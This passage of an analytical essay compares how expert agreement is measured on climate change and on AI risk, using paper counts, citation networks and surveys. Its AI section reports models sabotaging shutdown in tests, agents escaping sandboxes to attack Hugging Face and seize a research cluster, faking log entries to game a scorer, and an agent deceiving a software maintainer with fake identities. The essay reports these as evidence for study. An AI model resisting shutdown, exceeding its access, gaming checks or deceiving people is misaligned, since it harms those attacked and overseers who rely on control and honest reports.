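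Many readers also misunderstand the probability terms. In one survey cited in the 2021 chapter, with 10,792 responses from 24 countries, people took statements of high likelihood to mean something less likely than the IPCC intended, even when they could see its definitions. A reader told in 2007 that something was "very likely" may well have thought its probability was much lower than nine in ten.

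### What researchers have seen AI systems do

Some of the evidence about AI comes from controlled tests, such as the blackmail experiment that Chatonsky describes. In another test, in 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risk, gave models simple maths problems. It warned them that the computer would shut down partway through and told them to allow this. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

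Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had also been asked to finish the problems. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions and reported that some still resisted. This exchange took months. AI researchers can change one condition and run the test again, whereas climate scientists have only one planet and had to use models to estimate what would have happened without human emissions.

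But a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. They also found that models broke the rules less when their reasoning mentioned being tested. So some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests, and the rate in ordinary use may be higher than 0.4 per cent.

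### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself) has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. About 700 of these agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

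The problem had started in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left a note in an internal software store on 12 May, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May.

In late June agents gained administrator rights over the software store. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not realise how important the board was. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

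By the following evening, agents had set up another message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests frontier AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information.

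On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's servers. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of servers, took more credentials, and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems, and by 19 July they controlled one of its research clusters. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests, and on 20 July it connected the tests with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that none of its customer data was affected.

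Many agents had tasks they could not complete by the permitted route. OpenAI found 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents quickly found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would probably check their logs and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on a search for answers. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the hidden code.

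Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined it anyway, although a few declined. One stopped because it had no authorisation, then continued after another agent posted "GO". At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their logs, and about 7 per cent of the logs contain faked entries, apparently small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

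The evidence that the behaviour happened is very strong. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators all describe the break-in, and the investigators estimate they had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read those records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. That leaves some doubt about the agents' reasoning, but hardly any about the break-in.

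### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a second case. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

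In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged this in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. AISI's security team detected the activity on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems.

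These numbers are small. All the unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The uncertainty would be about 12 percentage points either way if the runs were independent, but they weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely this behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents reasoned as if the exercise were fictional.

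### What caused it

OpenAI has evidence that training contributed. When it reviewed the training of the main model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not meant to touch. Some earned rewards for this, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply during training. OpenAI thinks this began because it had taught its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and they carried the habit over to situations without such a tool.

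The test set-up mattered too. Agents whose tasks had no permitted solution kept looking for other ways to pass, and OpenAI had given some of them enormous amounts of computing power to keep trying. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

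Misconfiguration may explain part of the British case. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI doesn't think this is the full explanation, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. It also admits that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because nobody had thought this necessary. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls conduct like this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name suggests a system that carries out a request without the limits the person took for granted.

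Climate scientists can estimate how much each cause contributes to warming because the effects roughly add up, as they did in the example with g and s. The causes of AI misbehaviour may multiply instead, so we may not be able to say which of these explanations is correct or what share of the blame each deserves. Suppose that a habit learned in training makes a break-in ten times as likely, and that an impossible task also makes it ten times as likely, so that together they make it a hundred times as likely. Removing either one would then prevent 90 per cent of break-ins, so one good experiment could seem to prove that training is to blame and another that the test is. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction therefore shows that the set-up matters a great deal, but not that training is harmless.

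The same causes can also be hard to separate. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were accidentally impossible because a file was missing or a tool did not work. When an agent found a forbidden way around the problem and earned a reward, the misconfiguration became part of its training.

A bigger obstacle is that almost nobody can check the claims about training. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so the only public evidence on that comes from OpenAI. OpenAI has been fairly candid, but outsiders can't test its explanation. By contrast, several groups in the United States, Britain, Japan and China independently calculate global temperature from the raw measurements. Giving outside researchers access to training records would probably do more to establish the cause than another dozen incidents would.

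### What it implies for more capable systems

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as "an outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. Its summary, from the same day, calls it a "warning shot" for the world. Both can be true, since a rare event can still show what is possible, but they suggest different forecasts. Better test design might prevent most repeats if the combination was a fluke. But if capable agents are good at finding such combinations, repeats will become more common as agents improve.

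There is some evidence for the more worrying view, that misbehaviour grows with ability. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they used more reasoning, and that models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable. AISI saw most of its incidents with one model, Mythos 5, and none with five of the seven. That could be because misbehaviour grows with ability or because there was something unusual about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and one model isn't enough to tell which. Greater ability could also make models better at following rules, if developers train them to.

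AI researchers have no equivalent of climate sensitivity, so they can't calculate future misbehaviour from past incidents. The IPCC uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes a system or what probabilities to use. That seems to describe the dispute about more capable AI fairly. According to the 2021 chapter, the IPCC's own probability terms cannot express this kind of uncertainty. It would therefore be a mistake to expect a body for AI to start with a statement like "very likely".

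### A baseline that keeps changing

Climate scientists usually measure warming against the average temperature for 1850 to 1900. Because they are still measuring the same planet, they can correct the old figures when they find errors in how sailors measured sea temperatures, and continue the record. AI companies replace their leading models within months. Each new model has different training and often different safeguards, and either could cause a change in behaviour.

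OpenAI has already restricted access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The METR and Redwood investigators could not run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI is also training newer models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. If those models behave better in the same tests, they may have become safer, or they may just have learned to recognize these tests. OpenAI has also improved its tools for finding misbehaviour, so a higher count next year could simply reflect better detection.

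A laboratory can run the same AI model a thousand times in a few days, so detection in a single model does not require the fifteen-year wait from the temperature example. With 1,000 independent runs, the uncertainty on a rate of 21 per cent would shrink from 12 percentage points to less than 3. But the result describes a model that its developer may soon retire, and establishing a trend requires a series of comparable results from many models.

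Developers could make such a series possible by keeping their old models and running the same tests on old and new ones together. They would have to keep some tests secret so that models could not learn them in training. Until then, researchers can mostly compare kinds of behaviour, not rates. OpenAI traces the cheating in July back to a much simpler program from about a decade ago, which learned to collect points in a boat-racing game by going in circles and never finished the race. Developers have replaced their systems many times since then, and the problem has come back in each generation.

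## Counts of published papers

Several groups have tried to measure agreement among climate scientists by counting their published papers. In all the counts, very few papers rejected a human cause for the warming. The counts also date agreement earlier than the IPCC did, partly because they measure agreement with a weaker claim. The same methods work badly for AI, because most AI papers don't address whether AI is dangerous.

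### Did scientists expect an ice age?

In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) tested a claim often made by people who distrust climate scientists, that the profession was predicting global cooling in the 1970s. They searched several journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 on the climate of the coming decades or century, and followed up references by hand. They found 44 papers that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that were neutral. By the end of 1983, other researchers had cited the warming papers 2,043 times and the cooling papers 325 times.

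The story that scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling had some basis. The northern hemisphere had been cooling since the 1940s, and Newsweek ran an article called "The cooling world" in 1975. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that four times as much dust and other fine particles in the air might trigger an ice age. Their paper received 144 of the 325 citations to papers predicting cooling. Critics soon found flaws in it, and by 1975 Schneider was publishing papers that pointed to warming.

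The share of papers pointing to warming grew during the period. Up to 1974, the list contains 13 warming papers, 10 neutral ones and 5 cooling ones, so fewer than half pointed to warming. From 1975 to 1979, it contains 31 warming papers, 10 neutral ones and 2 cooling ones.

The counts are strong evidence against a cooling consensus, which would have produced many papers on cooling and hardly any on warming. They are weaker evidence for a warming consensus, because Peterson and colleagues counted a paper as pointing to warming if it estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, even if it made no forecast. A scientist could publish such an estimate and still expect cooling from particles to outweigh warming from carbon dioxide. But the timing of the shift does fit that of the Charney report, which did not mention cooling.

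### One set of abstracts, four percentages

In 2004 Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts of scientific papers from 1993 to 2003 that matched the phrase "global climate change". None rejected the view that humans were causing global warming. She counted 75 per cent as endorsing it, assuming that people who write about the effects of warming or about cutting emissions accept that humans are the cause.

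John Cook and his colleagues later rated almost the same set of papers by stricter rules, which lowered the share of endorsements by 47 percentage points, to 28 per cent. They rated the other 72 per cent as taking no position, and they too found no rejections.

Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. The raters were volunteers from the website Skeptical Science and could not see a paper's authors or journal. Two people rated each abstract on a scale from saying that humans are the main cause of recent warming to saying that they cause less than half of it. They initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed on 16 per cent, and another person decided those.

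The result became famous as "97 per cent", but the same ratings support very different figures.

| What counts as agreement | Abstracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a human cause, out of all abstracts | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Endorses a human cause, out of those that take a position or call the cause uncertain | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Neither rejects a human cause nor calls it uncertain, out of all abstracts | 11,826 of 11,944 | 99.0% |
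| Says that humans are the main cause, out of all abstracts | 64 of 11,944 | 0.5% |

### The critics and the reply

A critique in Ikon London Magazine objects to how Cook's team got 97 per cent from the ratings. It says the team left out the two-thirds of abstracts that expressed no opinion, and that it changed the question. The introduction to the team's paper defined the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming, but only 64 abstracts say this, and the critics accept only 41 of those.

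Cook's team had anticipated the first complaint. Scientists tend to write about what is still in dispute, so they rarely use an abstract to restate what everyone in the field accepts. To check this, the team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text. About 1,200 replied, rating 2,142 papers. They rated 62.7 per cent of the papers as endorsing a human cause, 35.5 per cent as taking no position and 1.8 per cent as rejecting a human cause. More than half of the papers with no position in the abstract endorsed a human cause when rated in full. Of all the papers that authors rated as taking a position, 97.2 per cent endorsed a human cause.

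This answers most of the first complaint, although only 14 per cent of the authors replied. It also supports the critics slightly, because the volunteers missed a larger proportion of the rejections than of the endorsements. For these same papers, the volunteers found 12 rejections and 791 endorsements, while the authors reported 39 and 1,342. Even by the authors' count, though, only 39 of the 2,142 papers were rejections.

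The critics have a better case that the question changed. Cook's team counted a sentence saying that greenhouse gas emissions "contribute to global climate change" as an endorsement, and someone who blamed humans for a tenth of the warming could have written it. But a strict test should count only explicit statements about the human share on both sides. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) used the same scale on a random sample of 3,000 abstracts from 88,125 papers added to a journal database between 2012 and 2020. Nineteen abstracts said that humans were the main cause and one said that humans caused less than half of the warming. That is 95 per cent agreement on the critics' own question, though 20 abstracts is a small sample.

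Lynas and colleagues then set aside 282 papers that were not about climate science. Four of the remaining 2,718 rejected a human cause, so 99.85 per cent did not. Excluding the papers that took no position as well, as Cook's team did, lowers the figure to 99.53 per cent. Lynas's team also used software to search the whole collection for words that suggest scepticism, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and found 28 sceptical papers among the 1,000 that ranked as most likely to be sceptical. The random sample implies that the collection contains roughly 120, or little more than one paper in a thousand, so the software probably missed most of them.

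About 31 per cent of all abstracts in this sample endorsed a human cause, slightly less than in Cook's, even though the evidence had become much stronger in the meantime. That share is therefore a poor measure of how far scientists agree. In 2015 James Powell similarly argued that Cook's method would find no consensus on plate tectonics, because few geologists bother to say that they accept it. Some of Cook's co-authors replied that geologists accept it implicitly, for example by writing about how the sea floor spreads.

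Lynas and colleagues, like Powell, prefer to define consensus as the absence of clear rejection, so that raters don't have to guess what an abstract implies. This is reasonable for climate science, where scientists' ratings of their own papers suggest that silence usually meant acceptance. In a field where nobody has checked whether silence means acceptance, this definition would count people who have never thought about the question as agreeing.

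### What the counts can date

Among Cook's abstracts that stated a position, the share endorsing a human cause rose by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, to around 98 per cent in 2011. At that rate, the share would have been about 96 per cent in 1991. Yet the IPCC said in 1990 that the warming could be largely natural.

The paper counts and the IPCC probably differ because they measured agreement with different claims. By 1991 most researchers accepted the theory that emissions warm the planet, and a paper on cutting emissions could count as an endorsement just for accepting it. The IPCC was asking whether the human effect had already appeared in the temperature record.

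Large counts also consist mostly of recent work. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) covered about 200,000 papers on climate change and found that 93 per cent had appeared after 2000. Most were therefore published after the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence on climate. Counts like these can show that agreement became very broad, but they are a poor guide to when it happened.

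### Citation networks

Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, tried to date agreement without anyone having to judge what the papers say. They built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is a link. An algorithm sorts the papers into groups that mostly cite their own members, and a number called modularity, or Q, measures how separate the groups are:

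Q = share of citations within groups − share expected within groups by chance

Suppose two equally large camps disagree about whether a chemical causes cancer, and 90 out of 100 citations are to papers in the same camp. If everyone cited at random, about 50 would be, so Q, the difference between the two shares, is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Years later both camps accept the same answer, only 60 citations in 100 stay within a camp, and Q has fallen to 0.10.

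The reasoning is that people in a dispute build on their own side's results. Once they all accept a claim, they cite the same work for it and stop arguing about it, so the old division no longer predicts who cites whom. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) explain that modularity has to fall to a low level and stay there to indicate consensus.

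The method indicates that a consensus on climate change formed in the early 1990s, a few years before the IPCC's 1995 statement. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman 2012) describes the climate literature as a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions. 1950s research on smoking repeatedly returned to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism was flat, because scientists kept responding to critics outside the field whose objections they considered irrelevant.

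The vaccine case shows that scientists can publish many papers on a question without being divided over it. The same was true of research on the children of same-sex couples. Adams and Light found that researchers had agreed early in this century that these children fare no differently from other children. In 2013 a US Supreme Court justice still said that sociologists disagreed considerably about this.

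Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats every citation as friendly. If the two camps in the example attacked each other's papers often enough, Q could fall to 0.10 while they disagreed as much as ever. Shwed and Bearman answered that their critics had misunderstood what the groups were for, and that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would bring back the expert judgement they wanted to avoid. This explains why they ignore the difference, but doesn't show that ignoring it is harmless. They get better support from a study of one immunology journal, which found that only about 2 per cent of more than 750,000 references were negative. The share could be higher in a bitter dispute.

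Modularity can also change for reasons unrelated to agreement. In HIV/AIDS research it generally rose from 1988 to 2008, according to *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, as specialists formed more separate communities, which they can do without disagreeing. It dropped sharply partway through, after the journals began labelling papers by discipline in 1999. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) links falling modularity to the emergence of new fields, so a field that is just forming could look like one reaching agreement. Modularity also depends heavily on the analyst's choices. In one of that paper's tests, modularity for the same body of work ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, depending on how many papers had to cite two works together before the analysts linked them.

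### Counting AI papers

*Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) searched about four million papers from 2000 to 2015 for phrases that signal disagreement, such as "contrary to previous studies". It found the least disagreement in mathematics and computer science and the most in the social sciences and humanities. This does not show that AI researchers agree about risk, because the papers are old and come only from one publisher's journals, and much of the argument about AI risk takes place in essays, interviews and open letters.

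The denominator problem is worse when counting endorsements in AI papers. In an invented example, researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in a year, and 1,000 of them discuss whether people could lose control of AI. Of those, 900 call it a serious danger and 100 reject the idea. Then 90 per cent of the papers that take a position call loss of control a serious danger, but 0.9 per cent of all papers do.

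The broad definition, which counts a paper as agreeing with any claim it doesn't reject, doesn't help here because it finds almost total agreement with opposite claims. It counts 99.9 per cent of the papers as agreeing that loss of control is a serious danger, and 99.1 per cent as agreeing that it is not. With Cook's abstracts, the same definition would produce at most 67 per cent agreement that humans are not causing the warming, since a third of the abstracts contradict that claim.

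Asking authors about their papers, as Cook's team did, would help less for AI than it did for climate. A biologist who studies how fish respond to a warming sea usually has some view of why the sea is warming, and the paper may depend on it. An engineer can make image recognition faster without a view on loss of control, and reading the whole paper would not reveal one.

Papers that take a position on the risk of losing control of AI may overrepresent people who worry about it, since people who consider it science fiction mostly work on something else. A count could therefore find 90 per cent agreement even if most AI researchers disagreed. Counting safety research as implicit endorsement, as Oreskes did with papers on cutting emissions, would overstate agreement further. Someone might study deception in AI models because they fear a catastrophe, or only because customers don't want a product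 that misleads them.

One could give more weight to influential papers. Petersen and colleagues compared 224 prominent climate contrarians who had published research with the 224 most-cited climate scientists. The scientists had 7.6 times as many citations, but the study selected them for their citations, so some gap was inevitable. A similar comparison would probably be even less informative for AI, since Hinton and LeCun are both famous and disagree about its dangers.

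Most of the climate counts also used journal databases and left out work that had not been peer reviewed. Peterson and colleagues excluded conference proceedings as not authoritative enough. AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, and often post it online as a preprint before it is reviewed. The evidence on the Hugging Face break-in came from company reports and an outside investigation, so a count limited to journal articles would miss it.

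A careless count that includes preprints and company blog posts would treat one experiment as three if it appeared in both forms and as a conference paper. A company can also decide not to publish a result that makes its product look dangerous. A report with data that nobody else can obtain would count the same as a short opinion paper.

A citation network study would not require deciding what each paper endorses, but its result could be hard to interpret. AI safety researchers often study loss of control and misuse, while AI ethics researchers tend to study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. If the two groups seldom cite each other, they may disagree or just be working on different problems, like the HIV specialists. An increase in citations between them could mean that they are reaching agreement, arguing more or merging into a single field.

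Networks also show changes slowly. The HIV study grouped papers into four-year windows. A four-year window ending in October 2026 would begin before the release of ChatGPT and mix papers about very different systems.

Counting works better when the claim is narrow. Peterson and colleagues needed only 71 papers to refute the cooling story. For AI, researchers could take a claim such as "models break rules less often when they recognise a test", collect every experiment that bears on it, including those in preprints and company reports, and sort them by result. They would have to merge duplicates and check which results outsiders had replicated. Such a count could show whether the results agree, even if the people who ran the experiments had never stated a view on catastrophe.

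## Surveys and signed statements

Surveys avoid the main weakness of paper counts, because researchers can ask people what they think instead of guessing from an abstract. But in climate surveys, the choice of whom to ask and the wording of the question have each changed the result by tens of percentage points. Choosing whom to ask is harder for AI, because few of the people who build AI systems study whether those systems are dangerous.

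### Thirty years of asking climate scientists

In 1991 Gallup polled 400 members of two American professional societies, one for geophysicists and one for meteorologists. About two-thirds said that human-induced warming was already happening, and about a tenth said it wasn't. The columnist George Will wrote that 53 per cent of the scientists did not believe any warming had occurred, and Gallup corrected him.

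The social scientist Dennis Bray and the climate scientist Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists three times. In 1996 they posted questionnaires to 1,000 people in Germany, the United States and Canada. They ran the 2003 survey online, and someone passed the password to a mailing list of climate sceptics, so nobody knows how many replies came from climate scientists. In 2008 they emailed about 2,000 people.

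Three other teams ran larger surveys. Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009) wrote to 10,257 Earth scientists. Bart Verheggen and colleagues (2014) surveyed people who had published on climate change, and Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) repeated Doran and Zimmerman's survey ten years later.

| Year of survey | Replies (response rate) | Statement, in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Gallup | 400 (unknown) | Human-induced warming is happening | 67% |
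| 1996, Bray and von Storch | 412 (about 40%) | Climate change is mostly human-caused | about 40% |
| 2003, Bray and von Storch | 530 (unknown) | Climate change is mostly human-caused | just over 50% |
| 2008, Bray and von Storch | 373 (18%) | Most recent or near-future change is human-caused | 84% |
| 2008, Doran | 3,146 (31%) | Human activity is a significant factor | 82% |
| 2012, Verheggen | 1,868 (29%) | Greenhouse gases caused over half the recent warming | 66% |
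| 2019, Myers | 2,780 (25%) | Humans are causing the warming | 91% |

Agreement seems to fall between 1991 and 1996, just as the evidence was getting stronger and the IPCC first reported a discernible human influence. The likely reason is that the later question, whether humans were mostly to blame, was harder to agree with. The drop from 82 to 66 per cent between 2008 and 2012 probably has a similar cause. About a fifth of Verheggen's respondents also declined to give a figure for the human share, and leaving them out raises the 2012 result from 66 to about 84 per cent.

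The three Bray and von Storch surveys come closest to a consistent series. They suggest that a majority of climate scientists accepted humans as the main cause of climate change by around 2003, and a large majority by 2008. That is about a decade later than the date from citation networks, and slightly later than the IPCC's "likely" in 2001. The leaked password makes the middle figure unreliable, but the rise from 40 to 84 per cent is too large for the leak to explain.

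### More expertise, more agreement

Doran and Kendall Zimmerman's 82 per cent figure is for all the Earth scientists they surveyed, many of whom never work on the climate. Only 47 per cent of the petroleum geologists called human activity a significant factor, compared with 75 of the 77 climatologists who published mainly on climate change. The climatologists' result is one source of the famous 97 per cent figure. Verheggen's team found 90 per cent agreement among people with more than ten climate papers, compared with 66 per cent overall. Myers's team identified 153 climate experts from their publications, and 98.7 per cent of them said the warming was mostly human-caused.

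Knowing the evidence probably explains most of the agreement, but these groups differ in more than expertise. Petroleum geologists have an obvious interest in the answer. Neil Stenhouse and colleagues surveyed members of the American Meteorological Society and found that political ideology predicted members' views on warming somewhat better than expertise did.

These questions all concern the cause of warming. Scientists agreed much less when surveyed about catastrophe. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace asked roughly 400 climate scientists whether warming might run away past a point of no return. Of the 113 who replied, 13 per cent said this was probable, 32 per cent said it was possible and 47 per cent said it probably wouldn't happen. That split is a fairer comparison for surveys about AI and extinction than Doran's 97 per cent.

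### Four rounds of asking AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its report on the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, more than a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face.

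In the question that gets the most attention, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in 2016 were instead asked for the chance that the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column of the table shows when respondents thought such machines would be as likely as not to exist.

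| Year of survey | Replies (response rate) | Median chance of the worst outcome | Even odds of machines doing every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 10% | 2042 |

Researchers became more worried between 2023 and 2024, but by much less than the doubling of the median suggests. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5 per cent until half the respondents say 10 or more, and then it jumps. In 2023 roughly 40 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, puts the 2024 figure at 51 per cent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

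The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents give very high answers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2, the same as in 2023. Neither figure describes what a typical pessimist or a typical optimist thinks.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania points to the spread in the survey answers. A quarter of the 2024 respondents said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The respondents did disagree about the number, but their answers imply wide agreement that the risk isn't zero. One of his readers argued that 2 per cent and 17 per cent call for much the same policy. Whether that is right depends on what the policy costs, which the survey didn't ask about.

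### The people who don't reply

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate how worried the field is. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 round, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked a critic how large this bias could plausibly be. He gave the example of worried researchers being three times as likely to reply as everyone else.

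One can work out what that would do. If a share t of all the invited researchers would put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and they are three times as likely to reply, then their share of the replies is

3t / (3t + 1 − t)

This equals the 51 per cent of 2024 when t is about 26 per cent. So even with a strong bias, about a quarter of the field would see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That is much less than half, but it would still be remarkable for so many people in a profession to believe this about their own product.

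Climate surveys had this problem too, since most got replies from fewer than a third of the people they contacted. But near-unanimous results hardly depend on who replies. The same correction lowers Doran's 97 per cent of publishing climatologists to about 93. A low response rate can therefore hide whether a minority or a majority holds a view in AI, but it could not have created the agreement among climate specialists.

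Grace's team checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most of the groups it could compare had replied at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, although the opinions of people who never answered remain unknown. One participant in the online discussion suggested inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering them $100 each, which would probably be more informative than another round of 20,000 emails.

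Another problem is that AI Impacts probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, as Portfolio notes. These researchers now publish less at the conferences that supply the email addresses for its invitations.

### How wording moves the AI results

In the 2023 round, some randomly chosen respondents got a narrower version of the extinction question, limited to extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 per cent, twice the 5 per cent for the general question. The narrower outcome can't logically be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Naming the cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

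The dates in the table are just as fragile. Researchers surveyed in 2024 gave even odds that every occupation could be fully automated by 2098, and even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives a gap of 69 years for the previous round. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so much of the 56-year gap in 2024 must come from the phrasing. The dates have moved closer to the present in each round, but they shifted less over eight years of AI progress than they do when the question is worded differently.

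Other surveys make AI researchers look more or less frightened depending on how much the question asks of them.

- Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, reported that about a third of researchers thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a disaster as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could have agreed.
- In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described by Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent could still have named something else.
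- AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 rated several scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information worried 83 per cent of them substantially or extremely, while powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46 per cent.

These results are compatible. Many AI researchers think an extreme outcome is possible, or even fairly likely by the standards of safety engineering, but worry more about deepfakes. Similarly, most people who own a smoke alarm take the risk of fire seriously without it being their main concern.

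Agreement is broadest on the modest claim that AI safety research should get more priority. In 2016, 47 per cent of researchers wanted society to give AI safety higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports 68 per cent in a later, slightly different survey, and in the 2024 round 72 per cent wanted more safety research. But the 2021 paper defined AI safety to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which even an engineer who finds talk of extinction absurd would probably support.

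Researchers agree much less about slowing down. In 2024, 34 per cent said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower pace and 29 per cent chose the current one.

### A small poll from October 2026

Opinions may have changed since the Hugging Face break-in. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 39 per cent wanted frontier development to slow down and another 16 per cent wanted a temporary halt.

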